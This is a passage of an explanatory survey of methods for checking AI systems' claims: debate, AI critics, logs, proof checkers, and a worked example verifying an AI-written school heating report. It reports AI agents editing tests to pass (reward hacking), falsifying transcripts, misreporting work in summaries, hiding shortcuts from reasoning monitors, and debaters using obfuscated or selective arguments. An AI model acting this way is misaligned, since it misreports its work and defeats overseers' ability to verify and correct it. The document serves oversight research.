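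Another method divided each question into smaller ones and asked people to answer those the model was unsure of. This helped with long documents and factual research but made no difference to detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suspect that the smaller questions were about the conversation's topic instead of whether the speaker was deceptive. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues warned of a similar loss of context when tasks are very small.

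Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, chose tasks on which both people and models make mistakes, such as recognising unsafe plans by AI agents. Their 416 raters worked through 3,957 items. The majority vote of three unaided people was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. On 12.7% of all items, people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so a perfect router, which always picked the right answer if either had it, would have scored 78.0%. People's errors overlapped less with the models' errors than two models' errors did with each other, so a person provided more independent evidence than a second model.

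In practice, routing captured almost none of this gain. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and kinds of help. Even with the best routing rule for each combination, chosen after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the people or the AI, whichever was better. The right cases were hard to identify because a system's confidence can be low where people are no more accurate, and high where they would have corrected it.

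The help that Shi and colleagues tested made people less likely to correct the AI:

| | Accuracy on all items | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 62.5% | 36.7% (Sonnet), 36.2% (Gemini) |
| Three possible answers with reasons, from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% |
| Smaller questions, mostly with suggested answers, from Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% |

People who used the smaller questions corrected far fewer of the AI's errors, although the middle column alone might suggest that the questions helped. Correcting those errors is the main reason to have human overseers. On detailed plans that were unsafe, unaided people gave the right verdict 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% for people with the two kinds of help.

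Sonnet's possible answers appeared in random order and without confidence scores, to discourage people from picking its top answer. People still tended to miss the right answer. In one set of questions about deception, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but the right answer was on the list, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. An answer that Sonnet ranks highly may also convince people, even if they don't know how it ranked the answers.

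These results conflict with DeepMind's less than they appear to. Neither follow-up tested the only kind of help that worked in the DeepMind experiments, which was quoted evidence without a suggested answer. Shi and colleagues' assistants couldn't search the web, and on one set of factual questions, the three possible answers they gave lowered people's accuracy by 26.3 points. The groups in that study also weren't randomised, so differences between them may partly reflect who took part.

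### Explanations, evidence and what people see first

Over-reliance was a familiar problem before the DeepMind experiments. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to do better than both when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

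Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations could make people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Researchers had hoped that explanations would help people notice the AI's mistakes. In 2023, Si and colleagues tested people on fact-checking and found that language models helped, in the words of the paper's title, "except when they are convincingly wrong". Showing explanations for both sides reduced over-reliance but made people more likely to reject correct advice. According to Jain and colleagues, Si's team found that retrieved passages avoided over-reliance, so DeepMind's result on quotes had a precedent.

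A more recent experiment seems to contradict this. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people eight claims, an AI's verdict on each and two documents the AI had used. People could accept the verdict or do more research. They accepted 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and a written explanation made no significant difference to either figure.

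Much of the disagreement comes from the comparison groups. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, even the people who got no explanation saw the AI's verdict and its confidence, so the experiment could measure what an explanation added to the verdict's influence but not the influence of the verdict itself. DeepMind's unaided raters saw nothing from the AI. The outcomes differed too, since people can choose to do more research without reaching the right answer.

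When people had no explanation, 83% of them opened every document, but only 55% to 57% did when they had one. Even that is far more than the 10% to 28% who clicked on links to outside websites in earlier studies. Showing the passage next to the claim would be a simple improvement to an overseer's software. Warren and colleagues had hidden where the documents came from, though, and some people took statistics as a sign of a respectable source, much as the historians were impressed by a list of references.

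Seeing an answer first can influence people even when they then do their own research. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 difficult questions each, on law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. The research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. A likely reason is that a wrong answer usually contains several true statements, and confirming one of them feels like confirming the conclusion.

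Half the freelancers also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. The list didn't make them more accurate. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without the list and 75% for GPT-4. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to be useful to a non-expert. Ten people who never saw GPT-4's answers also scored 73%, although the group is too small to show that the answers made no difference.

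Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's can reduce over-reliance, according to earlier research that Jain and colleagues cite. But Recchia's freelancers gave an initial estimate before they saw GPT-4's answer and still over-relied on it. People have little reason to stand by an initial guess about Lojban grammar. A blind check, in which people do their research before they see the AI's answer, would probably work better.

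### AI critics

An AI critic looks for faults in an answer instead of giving its own. This suits a human overseer because a good criticism points to something they can check, such as an input that makes a program fail. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises earlier work in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, although the critics also reported problems that didn't exist.

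In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a model that critiques code. It did better than individual people, but according to Jain and colleagues, people working with it did no better than it did alone. A person can improve on a critic by rejecting its false alarms, but may also dismiss some of its correct criticisms.

AI critics have improved since then. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of papers from *Nature* and related journals. All three AI reviewers scored higher than the lowest-rated human reviewer on correctness, significance and evidence, and they raised some issues that no human had. But they sometimes lacked knowledge of the specific field and overstated minor problems. AI reviewers also repeated one another's points much more often than human reviewers did (21% against 3%), so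 a second AI critic would add less than a second person. The study didn't test whether an editor who read the criticisms would make better decisions.

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic improves judges' decisions, but their judges were weaker AI models. A stronger model proposed an answer to a coding or logic problem and argued for it, and in some trials a critic then agreed or disagreed. The critic improved the judges' verdicts in three of five pairings of models, mostly because the judges approved fewer wrong answers. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement.

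In the other two pairings, the critic was hardly better than the judge at recognising a wrong answer. The judge also checked less when there was a critic, and summarised the critic's objection instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and people may behave differently. But an overseer can check for both conditions by giving the critic some answers already known to be right or wrong and recording whether reviewers test its objections.

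### Why debate experiments disagree

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as an oversight method in 2018, hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. Experiments often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that researchers assign and that is wrong half the time.

Early results on debate were mixed. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that when the judge couldn't read the text but the debaters could, judges did better with debate than with consultancy, which uses a single adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that many of the judges' mistakes in consultancy happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent who has read the text can quote the passage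 that the other side left out.

Debate has a clear advantage when the judge lacks information. If the judge can see everything, the debaters have to help by reasoning better, and the gains are smaller and less consistent. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that AI judges with all the information often did no better with a debate than when they answered the question themselves.

Three experiments with human judges show a similar pattern, although they differ in many other ways:

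| | What the AI systems had that the judges lacked | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Reference sources on COVID-19 | 63.2% (debate), 61.4% (adviser) | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Much more knowledge of the subject | 41.3% (debate), 51.3% (adviser) | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Jain and colleagues | Little, because both could search the web | 67.3% | 64.9% | 69.8% |

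The first row comes from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), in which Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people to judge factual claims after questioning two AI debaters or one adviser. Half of the judges held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were sceptical. When a single adviser argued for a false answer against a judge who had started with the right one, the judge abandoned the right answer about half the time.

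In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with no special access to sources, debated unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which suggests that debate can help even without a text that only the debaters can read, as long as the debaters know much more than the judge. The size of the improvement is harder to interpret because the researchers had arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic, and people who abandon a false belief and then guess will be right half the time. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from judges doubting their initial belief rather than understanding the topic better.

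Carro and colleagues got their best result by having judges read the debate individually, then combining their votes, weighted by confidence. The combined votes were right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before the debate. Letting groups discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further, which is another reason to collect separate judgments before reviewers talk to each other. Individual judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, so a team could accept those verdicts provisionally and spend more time on the rest.

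How good debate looks also depends on what it is compared with. If researchers make a single adviser argue for the wrong answer in half the cases, a judge who always agrees with it will be right 50% of the time. If the adviser gives its own best answer and is right 88% of the time, the same judge will be right 88% of the time. The first kind of adviser is easy to beat, but an overseer who receives an ordinary AI answer usually has the second kind. The single adviser in the DeepMind row of the table is also the second kind, and debate did no better.

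Recchia and colleagues compared a method close to debate with advice from an AI that gave its own answer. They had 192 non-experts chat with GPT-3.5 about questions that it answered correctly 75% of the time. Half of the participants first read its arguments for both possible answers. This group was right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. On the questions that the AI got wrong, however, people who had read both sides were clearly more accurate. The researchers hadn't planned that analysis, so it needs repeating. If the result holds up, arguments for both sides would be most useful when an overseer already has some reason to doubt the AI's answer, such as low confidence or a disagreement with another checker.

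## Which AI claims can be checked against outside evidence

Quotes from search results helped the raters in the DeepMind experiments because other people had already published evidence. An overseer also has to judge claims that nobody has written about, such as what an AI agent did overnight or why a model preferred one answer to another. The investigators' steps may or may not work for these claims, depending on what evidence exists and whether the AI system could have produced it itself.

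### Published facts

Most of the investigators' steps also work for published facts. If a report gives a town's population as 84,000, the overseer can find the census table the figure came from, save a copy, check who published it and look for a second source that didn't copy the first.

Investigators establish when an image was taken, and someone checking the population figure similarly has to establish which year it describes, because a correct figure for 2011 is wrong in a sentence about 2026. Matching a scene to a map has no equivalent in this kind of check.

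### Calculations and code

Anyone with the data and the program can rerun a calculation, so it matters little who wrote the program. A second person can also do a blind check. The data still need a source, because rerunning a correct program on invented data gives the same invented answer.

An overseer can also rerun an analysis successfully and still miss the most important problem. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, discuss an AI agent that carries out a social science project. People would expect it not to calculate hundreds of statistics for different groups and then report only the most surprising, but its instructions might not say so. Suppose the agent reports that a training scheme raised earnings among workers aged 45 to 54 in small towns. The overseer reruns the code and gets the same number. If the agent had tested 200 groups at the usual 5% threshold,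 about 10 would have seemed to benefit even if the scheme did nothing. The overseer would need a record of the other 199 tests to discover this.

Passing tests is similarly limited evidence that code works. AI agents sometimes satisfy a task's checks while violating its intent, which researchers call reward hacking. Li, Xun and colleagues note that in slightly misconfigured training environments, AI systems have often edited the tests instead of solving the problem. Reward hacking is hard to measure because detection usually relies on people or AI judges, and both can be unreliable. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) addresses this by planting shortcuts in a well-known set of coding tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. An overseer can at least keep some tests where the agent can't see or change them.

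### Proofs that a program can check

A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from the rules and the earlier steps. It is a stronger check than any investigators have, because once it accepts a proof, the overseer doesn't have to understand the proof, trace its origin or ask for a second opinion.

The overseer still has to read the statement that the proof establishes. For example, an AI system might prove that a sorting program always returns a list in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list would also meet that condition, so the statement should also require the output to contain the same items as the input. A proof checker can't detect this omission, because the proof is valid, but a person often can, since the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

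### What an agent did

AI agents usually finish a job with a summary of what they did. An agent might write that it ran all 40 tests and they passed, when the system's log shows that it ran only 3. The overseer should believe the log, because separate software recorded each command as it happened. The agent wrote its summary afterwards, and its training may have rewarded summaries that people liked.

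A log can be much stronger evidence than an agent's own report. Suppose an agent that left a customer database unchanged reports this 99% of the time, and an agent that changed the database still denies it 60% of the time. A denial then has a likelihood ratio of 99/60, or 1.65, so by Bayes' rule it raises a 50% chance that the database is unchanged to 62%. If the logging software misses only 1 change in 100, a log showing no changes has a likelihood ratio of about 100 and raises the same 50% to 99%.

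This advantage disappears if the agent can edit the log. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluator METR, used about 1,300 transcripts and 70,000 messages to reconstruct what OpenAI's agents had done in a hacking incident, although agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts. An overseer can check for edits by comparing logs from two computers, such as the one that sent a file and the one that received it, much as investigators compare footage from two cameras that filmed the same explosion.

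People checking an AI agent's claims can also save the records and build a timeline, as open-source investigators do. They often can't publish their work in a form that outsiders can repeat, because the company that ran the agent owns the logs. Logs also show what the agent did but not why, so a deleted file could be evidence of tidying up or of concealment.

### Forecasts and judgments

Before a forecast event happens, the overseer can check the facts behind the forecast and save a dated copy of it, so that nobody can revise the forecast later. Checking the forecast against the event has to wait until the event happens.

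Even afterwards, a single outcome is little evidence of whether a forecast was sound. If a model gives a 70% chance of something that then doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been reasonable. If seven out of ten such forecasts come true, that is still weak evidence of skill, because a model whose forecasts came true only half the time would do at least that well about 17% of the time. Seventy out of 100 would be strong evidence, because such a model would almost never do that well. For a forecast about 2040, the overseer has only the system's record on shorter-term forecasts, and skill at those may not carry over.

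Many judgments are never confirmed or refuted by later events. If an AI system recommends one research project over another, the overseer can check the facts it cites and ask someone else to rank the projects without seeing the recommendation. If that person and the AI disagree, no outside record will show which is right, but comparing their reasons may reveal a factual disagreement that someone can check.

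### A model's account of its reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The model generates this text itself, so it is closer to an agent's summary than to a log of how the model reached the answer. The reasoning can also be false when the answer is right, as when Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning attributed its answer to a Google Maps search that the model couldn't have run.

Training can make written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that the share of shortcuts a model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% in a training run where Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning.

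Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words related to cheating became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%. An overseer who counted the words would have concluded that the model was cheating less. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then every 100 shortcuts at the start would have grown to 126 by the end, and the number left unmentioned would have grown from 11 to 46.

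In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and not part of any product, so the percentages don't describe Gemini 4 Argon itself.

Other kinds of training can have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes models that learned to cheat while writing as if they were solving the problem. This happened when training included a common penalty for moving far from the model's earlier behaviour.

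Source tracing and corroboration hardly apply to a model's stated reasons, because there is usually no outside record of them. But a stated reason implies something about what the model would do in other circumstances, and an overseer can test that. Suppose a model recommends a supplier because it is the cheapest. The overseer can raise that supplier's price above the others and ask again in a new session. If the model still recommends it, price was probably not the main reason. If the recommendation changes, that supports the explanation, though other factors may also have mattered. Anthropic's researchers use a similar method when they study why models misbehave. They treat the written reasoning cautiously and also look at what the model seemed to believe, what alternatives it had and how its behaviour changed in similar runs.

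### Selective evidence

All these checks get harder if the AI system, or the assistant helping the overseer, is misleading the overseer. It could do this without writing anything false. Suppose ten trials have tested a drug, and four found a benefit while six found none. A report that accurately cites only the four will pass every check of its citations, and an overseer who reads those four trials closely may become more confident in the wrong conclusion.

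To find trials that an AI system left out of its report, an overseer needs a list that the system didn't compile, such as a public trial register. An opposing AI system could also point out the omission, if the debate rules allow it. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found a similar problem when they tested a format in which the opponent had to pick one claim to dispute. A debater could make several true claims that together were misleading, and the opponent had no false claim to pick. Barnes and Christiano added a rule that lets the opponent dispute whether the claims together support the answer.

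An AI debater can manipulate a judge even when the judge reaches the correct verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can usually win with many different sets of true claims, and can choose among them to serve another purpose. For example, two AI systems might debate whether a bridge design is safe. The judge reaches the right answer, but comes away favouring one manufacturer because one debater took all its examples of good work from that manufacturer.

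In Holland and colleagues' mathematical model of debate, a slight bias in each round hardly affects who wins, but the information it conveys about a separate question can add up in proportion to the number of rounds. Checking several rounds together for a consistent bias limits this buildup but gives the judge more work. The analysis measures what someone could in principle learn from the transcript. It doesn't show that human judges would notice the bias or change their minds because of it.

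### Planted and synthetic sources

People can also create sources in order to mislead. The Doppelgänger campaign, a pro-Kremlin operation active in Europe since at least 2022, published false stories on websites that copied those of real newspapers and used similar web addresses. An overseer who checked only that a cited page existed, looked like a known newspaper's and supported the claim would have accepted these stories. Searching for the stories on the newspapers' real sites would probably have exposed them.

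Agreement between accounts is weak evidence if one operator runs them all. *Turning OSINV inside the machine* (Di Salvo, 2026) describes how the non-profit AI Forensics examined several hundred automated TikTok accounts in about 20 languages. The accounts' tens of thousands of AI-made posts drew billions of views, and only a fraction were labelled as synthetic.

The risk is greater for AI agents that can publish or edit pages, because the agent might cite something it or another agent wrote. An overseer can require a copy saved by an outside archive before the task began. This would rule out a page the agent created during the task, but not one somebody planted earlier.

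### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

An overseer can fail to find the flaw in a long argument even if all its sources are genuine. Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions in front of human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The honest debater knew the conclusion was wrong but couldn't identify the faulty step.

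*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates such obfuscated arguments with prime numbers. Suppose a very large number is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and no known method finds them in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims the number is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. The opponent knows that at least one of these statements is false, but would have to find a factor to show which one.

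Checking steps at random doesn't help much. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one error, a person who checks 20 steps has a 2% chance of finding it. Otherwise, the checks give the same result as they would for a sound argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a large argument only if a random search would probably find a flaw if there were one. This is true when the argument is small enough to check thoroughly, or when many steps would have to be wrong for the conclusion to be wrong.

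The geolocation of the Minab clip was robust in this second way. If Bellingcat's researchers had misread one power pole, the trees, walls and buildings would still have matched. A chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before can fail because of a single error. Barnes and Christiano believe that people can't justify many important decisions with arguments that are small or robust enough, partly because experts often rely on experience they can't turn into a short argument.

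### Prover-estimator debate

In an ordinary debate, the opponent narrows the dispute until it reaches something the judge can check. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one AI system proposes a large change to a program, and a second objects that one function returns a wrong value. The dispute narrows to a step in that function, then to the code library that step uses, and finally to which version of the library is installed. The judge can look up the version without understanding the whole program.

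Obfuscation works because the opponent has to find the error. One solution is to make the first debater write out the complete argument in enough detail for a person to judge, but this gives up most of the savings. Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose instead, asks less of the opponent:

1. A prover divides its claim into smaller claims.
2. An estimator gives the probability that each one is true.
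3. The prover picks a claim whose probability it thinks is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that claim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

The prover gains points for correctly predicting the direction of an error in the estimator's probabilities, with more points for a larger error. Suppose that one of ten smaller claims is false and neither system can tell which. The estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. The prover can't do better than pick one at random, which will probably be true, so the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error falls to about 1 percentage point. The estimator can therefore indicate that one of the claims is probably false without having to find it, and the prover gains very little by hiding the error.

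Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average, but an honest prover needs more favourable conditions. It must know the answer to every smaller claim, and small changes in those claims' probabilities must not greatly change the conclusion, a condition they call stability. If the only available argument for a true claim is unstable, the prover loses. This errs on the side of caution, but an overseer who used the method would sometimes reject correct work.

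The estimator also needs somewhat more computing power than the prover. The bound in the proof grows roughly eightfold with each additional part, so the prover can divide a claim into only a few parts at a time. A July 2026 version corrects an error in the original definition of stability that affected the main theorem.

### Rejecting arguments that depend on one item

Li, Xun and colleagues propose a simpler protocol that relies on the same condition. Suppose the debaters agree that a modelling assumption is justified if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. The first debater says that 66 do. If the assumption isn't justified, at least 17 of those 66 must be false examples, so checking one at random has about a one in four chance of exposing a false example, and checking ten different papers has a 96% chance.

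If the debater says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single false example would change the result, and checking ten of the 50 would find it only 20% of the time. Under the new protocol, the opponent can win by showing that the argument is this sensitive to error, so debaters have to offer arguments that still hold despite a few mistakes.

Each additional level of division makes an error harder to find. If the chance of picking a false claim is one in four at each of three levels, a single run finds an error 1 time in 64, and it takes about 190 runs to have a 95% chance of finding one. This can still be far less work than checking everything.

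The guarantee applies to each question separately, whereas the earlier one held only on average. This matters because an advanced AI system might control which questions it gets wrong, as the UK AI Security Institute pointed out in 2025. That control would make an average accuracy of 99% much less reassuring.

Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it assumes nothing about how people answer its questions. Neither protocol protects against the systematic mistakes that real judges may make on certain topics. The institute listed these mistakes as an open problem, along with whether stable arguments are common in practice. The experiments with human judges don't settle either question. In those by Carro and colleagues, for example, the AI debaters argued freely for three rounds and weren't allowed to concede.

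### What investigators know about hostile sources

Open-source investigators regularly use material from sources they distrust, as they did with the Minab clip, and check it against evidence those sources don't control. They also know that a party to a war may publish genuine footage but leave out what happened before and after. This approach suits an overseer who doesn't know whether an AI system is honest.

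A deception campaign has to operate in the outside world, where it leaves traces, whereas a misleading paragraph from an AI system may leave none outside the company that runs it. The Doppelgänger campaign, for example, needed domain names, servers and accounts. The German newsroom Correctiv and the forensics organisation Qurium followed the chain of redirects to its copied sites through a Ukrainian service provider, and found signs pointing to Russia's defence ministry. The US Justice Department later corroborated their findings and seized about 30 domains.

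Investigators can usually guess what a hostile source wants, since the parties to a war have obvious interests. An overseer may not know what a misleading AI system is trying to achieve, or whether it is trying to achieve anything. Propagandists write mostly for the public, while an AI assistant answers one overseer directly and can adapt to that person's questions and doubts. Investigators' experience also comes from the deceptions they caught. Nobody knows how many fakes passed every check, so the public successes can't show how well these methods would work against a more capable deceiver.

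### Investigating the system behind a falsehood

Di Salvo argues that open-source investigators should examine both falsehoods and the systems that produce, spread and profit from them. Besides the TikTok accounts and Doppelgänger, the essay describes two cases. ProPublica matched most of the sellers in Google's advertising network to websites and apps, and found that major brands' advertisements were funding disinformation sites. Bellingcat and several news organisations linked an operator to a large deepfake pornography site.

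The main argument for this approach is that it scales. If an operation publishes 10,000 false stories and a fact-checker needs an hour for each, checking them all takes about five years of full-time work. Showing that one operator runs the copied newspaper sites discredits all the stories as evidence at once. An overseer who finds three invented citations in AI-written reports could similarly check whether the same search tool or model produced them, then look for others from that source. Some problems also can't be seen in any single output. Google studied a whole training run and found that its model had stopped mentioning many shortcuts.

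Di Salvo chose the four cases "to illustrate rather than to sample". All four exposed something, so they can't show how often such investigations fail, and the essay doesn't measure whether they reduced the amount of falsehood that people saw. A source's track record also doesn't settle whether an individual claim is true, because a propaganda outlet can publish a genuine video and a model with an excellent record can invent a citation. Reputation affects how likely a claim seems at first and how much checking it deserves, but the overseer still needs evidence about the claim itself.

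Lack of access is the biggest obstacle to applying Di Salvo's argument to AI. The four investigations relied on traces that outsiders could find, including leaked data. The Decoder reports that METR thinks independent researchers studying an AI incident would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Only the company can grant most of that access, so outsiders may be able to show that an AI system made a false claim but not find out why.

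## Checking one AI-written report from start to finish

An overseer who can't see inside the company that runs an AI system can still check the system's reports against outside evidence. The 2026 survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* found no paper that proposed a complete process combining cross-source fact-checking, provenance tracking and the detection of deliberately misleading content. Anyone who wants one has to build it from parts that researchers have tested separately, so nobody knows how accurate the whole process would be.

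In a hypothetical town with 13 schools, one school has tried heat pumps for a winter, and the other 12 have gas boilers that each cost £40,000 a year to run. An AI system writes a report for the council's property manager, who isn't an engineer. The report makes 200 factual claims and one recommendation, to spend £1.2 million on heat pumps for the 12 schools. Its main argument is that heat pumps cut heating costs by 30% at the pilot school, and that the same saving at the other 12 would be £144,000 a year, so the investment would pay for itself in about eight years.

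Before starting, the manager writes down that they will reject the recommendation if the payback period is longer than 15 years. A separate AI assistant helps with the checking.

### Splitting the report into claims

The manager asks the assistant to list every factual claim, along with the sentence it came from and any conditions, such as the year, the unit and the building. The manager doesn't ask whether the claims are true, because an early verdict could influence every later check.

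Software that splits text into claims rarely distorts them, but it can leave some out. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) tested several tools on 396 chatbot answers. The best tool was Claimify. 99% of the claims it extracted followed from the text, and they covered 88% of the checkable details. Another tool, VeriScore, was just as faithful but covered only 56%.

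Results from 2026 are similar. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) examined 500 extracted claims in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*. All of them kept the original meaning, and 96% began and ended in the right place. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports one error in 410 claims, plus 13 that readers couldn't understand without the surrounding text. People may miss more claims than software does. In a test reported in *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), reviewers found 68% of the claims in research papers, and the software found 88%.

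At 88% coverage, the assistant's first list would contain about 175 of the 200 claims. The manager has to find the others by comparing the list with the report.

A claim can also lose its context. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, a sentence mentions John Smith's support for government regulations in a podcast about electric vehicles. A tool might reduce this to "John Smith supports government regulations", and a checker who finds him opposing healthcare regulations would wrongly call the claim false. When Metropolitansky and Larson restored the missing context to Claimify's claims and searched again, the verdict changed for about 12% of them. At that rate, the verdict would change for about 24 of this report's claims, though some of the changes in the study may have come from the new search results.

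Showing the checker the whole report would restore the context, but it can also make an AI checker accept too many claims. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) gave six models a claim and the passage needed to judge it. When they added the question and the full answer that the claim came from, one model called 93% of claims supported, up from 54%. Three other small open models also got worse, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 changed much less. Writing the missing conditions into the claim itself is therefore safer.

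### Choosing the decisive claims

For each claim, the manager asks whether they would still accept the recommendation if the claim were false. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-level scale for this. The top level is for claims without which the argument fails, and the next is for evidence that directly supports those claims. The other three are for secondary support, background and irrelevant material.

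The manager puts 20 claims in the top two levels, including the 30% saving, the cost of installation, the price of electricity and the capacity of the schools' electricity supply. The assistant may suggest additions, but it can't remove anything from the list.

An assistant's average accuracy may overstate how well it judges the claims that directly answer a question. In Niwa and colleagues' data, these made up only a quarter of the claims in chatbot answers. All six models judged them less accurately than the supplementary claims, by 4 to 12 percentage points, although the gap was statistically significant for only three.

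### How many claims to check at random

Many reports can contain an error even when few of their claims are wrong. Luo and colleagues had four AI agents write 1,440 investment memos, with about 50 to 60 claims each, and used software to compare the claims with company filings. The filings contradicted only 1.2% to 1.8% of the claims, but 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim.

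If a fraction *p* of a large set of claims is false, the chance that *k* random checks include at least one false claim is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If 5% of claims are false, 60 checks have a 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one false claim. (If exactly 10 of 200 claims are false, the chance is 97%, because the manager never checks the same claim twice.) But if the only false claim is the one everything else depends on, 60 checks have only a 30% chance of including it.

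| Random checks | Chance of including at least one false claim, if 5% are false | Chance of including one particular claim out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 10% |
| 60 | 95% | 30% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |
| 190 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

These figures hold only if the checker recognises every false claim they look at. If the checker recognises only 80% of them, the chances for 60 checks fall to about 91% and 24%.

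The manager therefore checks all 20 decisive claims and a random 60 of the other 180. The random sample is used to estimate roughly how often the system made false claims. If three of the 60 are false, there are probably about nine false claims among the 180.

Errors also tend to occur together. Of the memos written by Codex, one of the four agents, 37% contained a contradicted claim, and those memos averaged three each. If the errors had been spread evenly, about 68% of the memos would have contained one. One memo stated in three sections that Home Depot hadn't disclosed a sales figure that was in its earnings release. When the manager finds an error, they should also check other claims that use the same figure or source.

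### Tracing the sources

For each of the 80 claims, the assistant finds the source, saves a copy and quotes the relevant passage or table row. It doesn't give a verdict, because quotes alone were the safest kind of help in Google DeepMind's experiments. *CompareDR* (2026) includes useful instructions for an AI checker, which should not treat the report's own text as evidence, rely on memory, or treat a failed attempt to get a source as a contradiction.

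Some claims have no citation of their own because the report cited the source several sentences earlier. *DEER* (2025) reports that existing citation checkers typically skip these claims, so the assistant has to look back for the source and may pick the wrong one. *RefVerifier* (2026) describes a tool that found every claim in its test manuscripts but attributed only 86% of them correctly.

Finding a number in the right document doesn't prove the claim, because the number may describe something else. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined 256 numerical claims in papers by AI research agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agents' files but came from a different experiment, measurement or run. A program that only checks whether a number appears somewhere would have accepted 87% to 95% of these.

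In the hypothetical report, the 30% saving is an error of this kind. The figure appears in the science block's row of the pilot's results. The whole school saved 12%. At that rate, the 12 schools would save £57,600 a year, and the payback period would be about 21 years.

### Looking for rival explanations

The manager could reject the recommendation now, but somebody might bring it back with a cheaper quote, so it's worth finding out whether heat pumps caused the 12% saving. Without showing the assistant the report, the manager asks it what else can lower a school's heating bill from one year to the next. The assistant suggests a mild winter, new insulation, shorter opening hours and a fall in fuel prices, and says what evidence would distinguish between them.

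Weather records show that the pilot winter required about 10% less heating than the one before. The old boilers would probably have cost about 10% less to run that winter, so the heat pumps account for a saving of only about 2%. The report's sentence "After the school installed heat pumps, its costs fell" is true, but it suggests the wrong cause for most of the saving.

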